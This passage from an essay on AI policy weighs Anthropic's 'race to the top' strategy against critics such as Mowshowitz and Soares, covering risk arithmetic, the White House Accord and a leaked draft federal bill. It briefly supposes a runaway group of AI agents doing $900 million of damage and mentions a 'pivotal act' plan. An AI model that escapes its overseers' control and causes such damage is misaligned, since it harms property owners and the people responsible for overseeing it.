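Some critics trace the problem to the years before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as their makers add data, computing power and parameters. Anyone who read it could see that spending more would probably produce better models. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that GPT-3 helped convince DeepMind to put more resources into this kind of research.

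Amodei's circle believed that somebody else would soon have done the same. Hao concludes that they were wrong, because no other company or investor committed comparable sums until after ChatGPT. If she is right, people who worried about AI did a great deal to start the race, but they did it at OpenAI with OpenAI's money. ChatGPT had already set off the rush by the time Anthropic sold its first model in 2023, so Anthropic's effect on the field's speed is probably smaller and certainly harder to isolate.

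A company that both raises standards and adds speed helps only if the first effect is larger. Suppose its example cuts everyone's risk by a fraction a, while the speed it adds raises the risk by a fraction b. The risk is then its original level multiplied by

(1 − a) × (1 + b)

If the company's example cuts risk by 20 percent, the company lowers risk overall as long as the extra speed raises it by less than 25 percent. Mowshowitz objects that a company could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by racing to the top from second place or a tie for first. The next table uses invented numbers to show what his argument depends on.

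| Position | Cut in risk from its example | Rise in risk from added speed | Risk, if it would otherwise be 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 20% | 15% | 92 |
| Second, with most of its influence | 15% | 5% | 89 |
| Second, with little influence | 5% | 5% | Just under 100 |

The more slowly a company's influence falls as it drops back, the better second place is. Anthropic has described how fast it falls differently at different times. After the White House Accord, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". In October Amodei told Calvin that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier and that he had learned this repeatedly. In his November essay he wrote that the race to the top still works from behind, though not quite as powerfully.

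These statements can both be true, since a company can be at the frontier without being first. But Anthropic's own history favours Mowshowitz. In the example that defenders of the race to the top cite most often, Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, when OpenAI had the stronger model, and OpenAI still followed with its own within three months.

A developer has better reasons than influence for wanting to be in front. Researchers need very capable models to study their dangers, and a company with no lead cannot follow Plan C, which requires it to stop for several months near the end. CA23 believes that Anthropic is following something like this plan. In this account, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and will then use its lead to work on alignment. Afterwards it would let AI improve itself rapidly and would gamble on a "pivotal act", a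 single decisive step that prevents anyone else from causing a catastrophe.

CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use for a pause. If so, the company would have sped up its rivals for years to gain a pause shorter than the six-week delay it began in November. That forecast may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic was several months ahead with Mythos in spring 2026. But the usual gap between American companies is much closer to CA23's figure than to the lead Plan C requires.

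### Why an example may not be enough

Competition improves some kinds of safety quickly, as when OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A fault that annoys customers costs a company money, and when one company fixes it, the others face pressure to do the same. Customers cannot notice a missing bioweapons test or a weak plan for controlling superintelligence, so they do not press companies to fix these problems.

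Slow adoption is another problem. At the current rate, METR's time horizons would grow about 26-fold in the 17 months that Meta took to follow Anthropic. By the time the last developer adopts a practice designed for earlier models, its own models could be far beyond what the practice can handle.

A careful company's example also has to persuade every rival, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each rival has an 80 percent chance of adopting a vital precaution in time, independently of the others. With five rivals, the chance that all of them adopt it is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. With the eight that the Future of Life Institute rated alongside Anthropic in 2026, it falls to 17 percent. A good example raises each rival's chance of adopting the precaution, but a binding rule also covers any rival that the example doesn't persuade.

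Even companies that make formal promises can fall short if nobody enforces them. The French company Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and in July 2026 the institute gave its safety framework an F. The race to the top therefore looks more useful as a way to invent and test practices that governments can later require than as a substitute for requiring them. This is close to Amodei's present view, since he also asks for laws.

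### A greater duty to change the rules

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that a company in Anthropic's position owes the world much more than a good example. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he notes that the leaders of AI companies admit to a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building them by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that is moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the job also takes on a greater duty to do everything in their power "to change the circumstances".

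A company that says it is doing something terribly dangerous only because others force it to should try hardest to remove that pressure. How hard it tries to change the rules is a test of whether its excuse is sincere. This argument does not require Anthropic to stop, and someone who accepts every step of the race to the top could still agree with it.

Soares thinks Anthropic fails this test, partly because of how it talks to the public. In a September 2026 interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei brought up Jacob Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A public that hears this from the industry's most worried chief executive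 has less reason to demand a slowdown.

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published 11 days after Soares's article, contains much of the reply Anthropic would probably give. He argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology will bring great benefits. He also believes that careful choices can make the risks very small. If he is right, Anthropic's duty is to make careful choices normal, and alarming people could be less useful than drafting laws and showing that the safeguards work. He also sets out five principles for such laws in the essay and announces Anthropic's training delay.

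Much of the disagreement is about how large the danger is. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good operations can make the risk small. He says Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify the race to the top. Someone who shares Soares's estimate of the danger will find a six-week delay and an outline of a law far too modest. On Amodei's estimate they are quite ambitious, particularly since no rival has to do the same.

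Other critics of Anthropic have much less in common with Soares. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared shortly before the company's share sale in November, accuses it of using "safety branding" to court investors, staff and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. The signatories include Soares and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition rare. The range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they don't necessarily agree on a remedy, and some would probably dislike the slowdown that others want.

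The signatories' charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges is only partly fair. The company publicly announced and defended its decision to drop the promise to pause, but it publicized some smaller changes much less. Their charge that it lobbied for "self-serving regulation" deserves a closer look, because lobbying is the most direct way a company can try to change the conditions it competes under.

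### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the broadest set of shared promises among American developers so far. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), its six corporate signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that they cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

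Some companies that had not followed Anthropic's example signed the Accord, including xAI, which had received an F in the safety index less than three months earlier. But Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four non-American companies in the index, have not signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and as reported they put no limit on the speed of development.

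Other chief executives have supported going further, at least in words. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. If they meant it, Karnofsky may be too pessimistic in expecting rivals to be delighted if Anthropic slowed down alone. But until somebody proposes definite terms, a company gives up nothing by supporting a joint slowdown. The same article reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

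### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic's most detailed attempt at federal rules was a draft bill that it shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked to the press in mid-October. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft put proposals the company had been making for months into legal language. Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown at the time, but the draft contained nothing on the pace of development because Anthropic was still working out whether and how to write such new ideas into law.

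Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and answers Cimino's defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Three parts of the bill caused most of the trouble.

| Subject | What the draft would have done | Mowshowitz's objection | Cimino's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Override significant parts of them | The federal standard was too weak to justify this | States would keep important powers, and Anthropic would make this clearer |
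| Dangerous models | Let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block one | The government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards | Such a strong power needs protection against abuse |
| Risk thresholds | Use the ones in California's law | They are too high | It is probably time to look at them again |

The dispute over blocking matters most if a catastrophe could happen quickly. Cimino compared the proposed procedure to emergency action against dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, and that even in workplace cases a court can act before the employer has a chance to respond. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The government would then have to prove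 its case with evidence shaped by the developer's choice of evaluator.

Anthropic had reason to worry, having lost two models overnight in June 2026 to an order it thought unjustified. Mowshowitz agrees that officials could abuse such a power, or threaten to, but he still thinks the company put its business interests first. A high burden of proof would protect a careful developer from a hostile official, but it would equally protect a reckless competitor, and Anthropic says a law is needed because of such competitors.

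The thresholds in California's SB 53 are high because legislators wrote them as a compromise. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A runaway group of agents that hurt nobody and did $900 million of damage would fall below these thresholds, although it might be an excellent warning of something worse. Mowshowitz argues that the politics have changed since then and that incidents such as the one at Hugging Face have made a stricter standard easier to defend.

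On state laws, Cimino explained that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that does not also limit regulation. Offering them something may be the only way to get a federal law. But Mowshowitz judged the draft as an opening offer, which normally asks for more than its author expects to get. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. By Soares's standard, a company doing everything in its power would have started with a stronger text and let its opponents bargain it down.

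The criticism seems to have had some effect. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying such a law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who had called the company's October position unacceptable, strongly agreed with both points.
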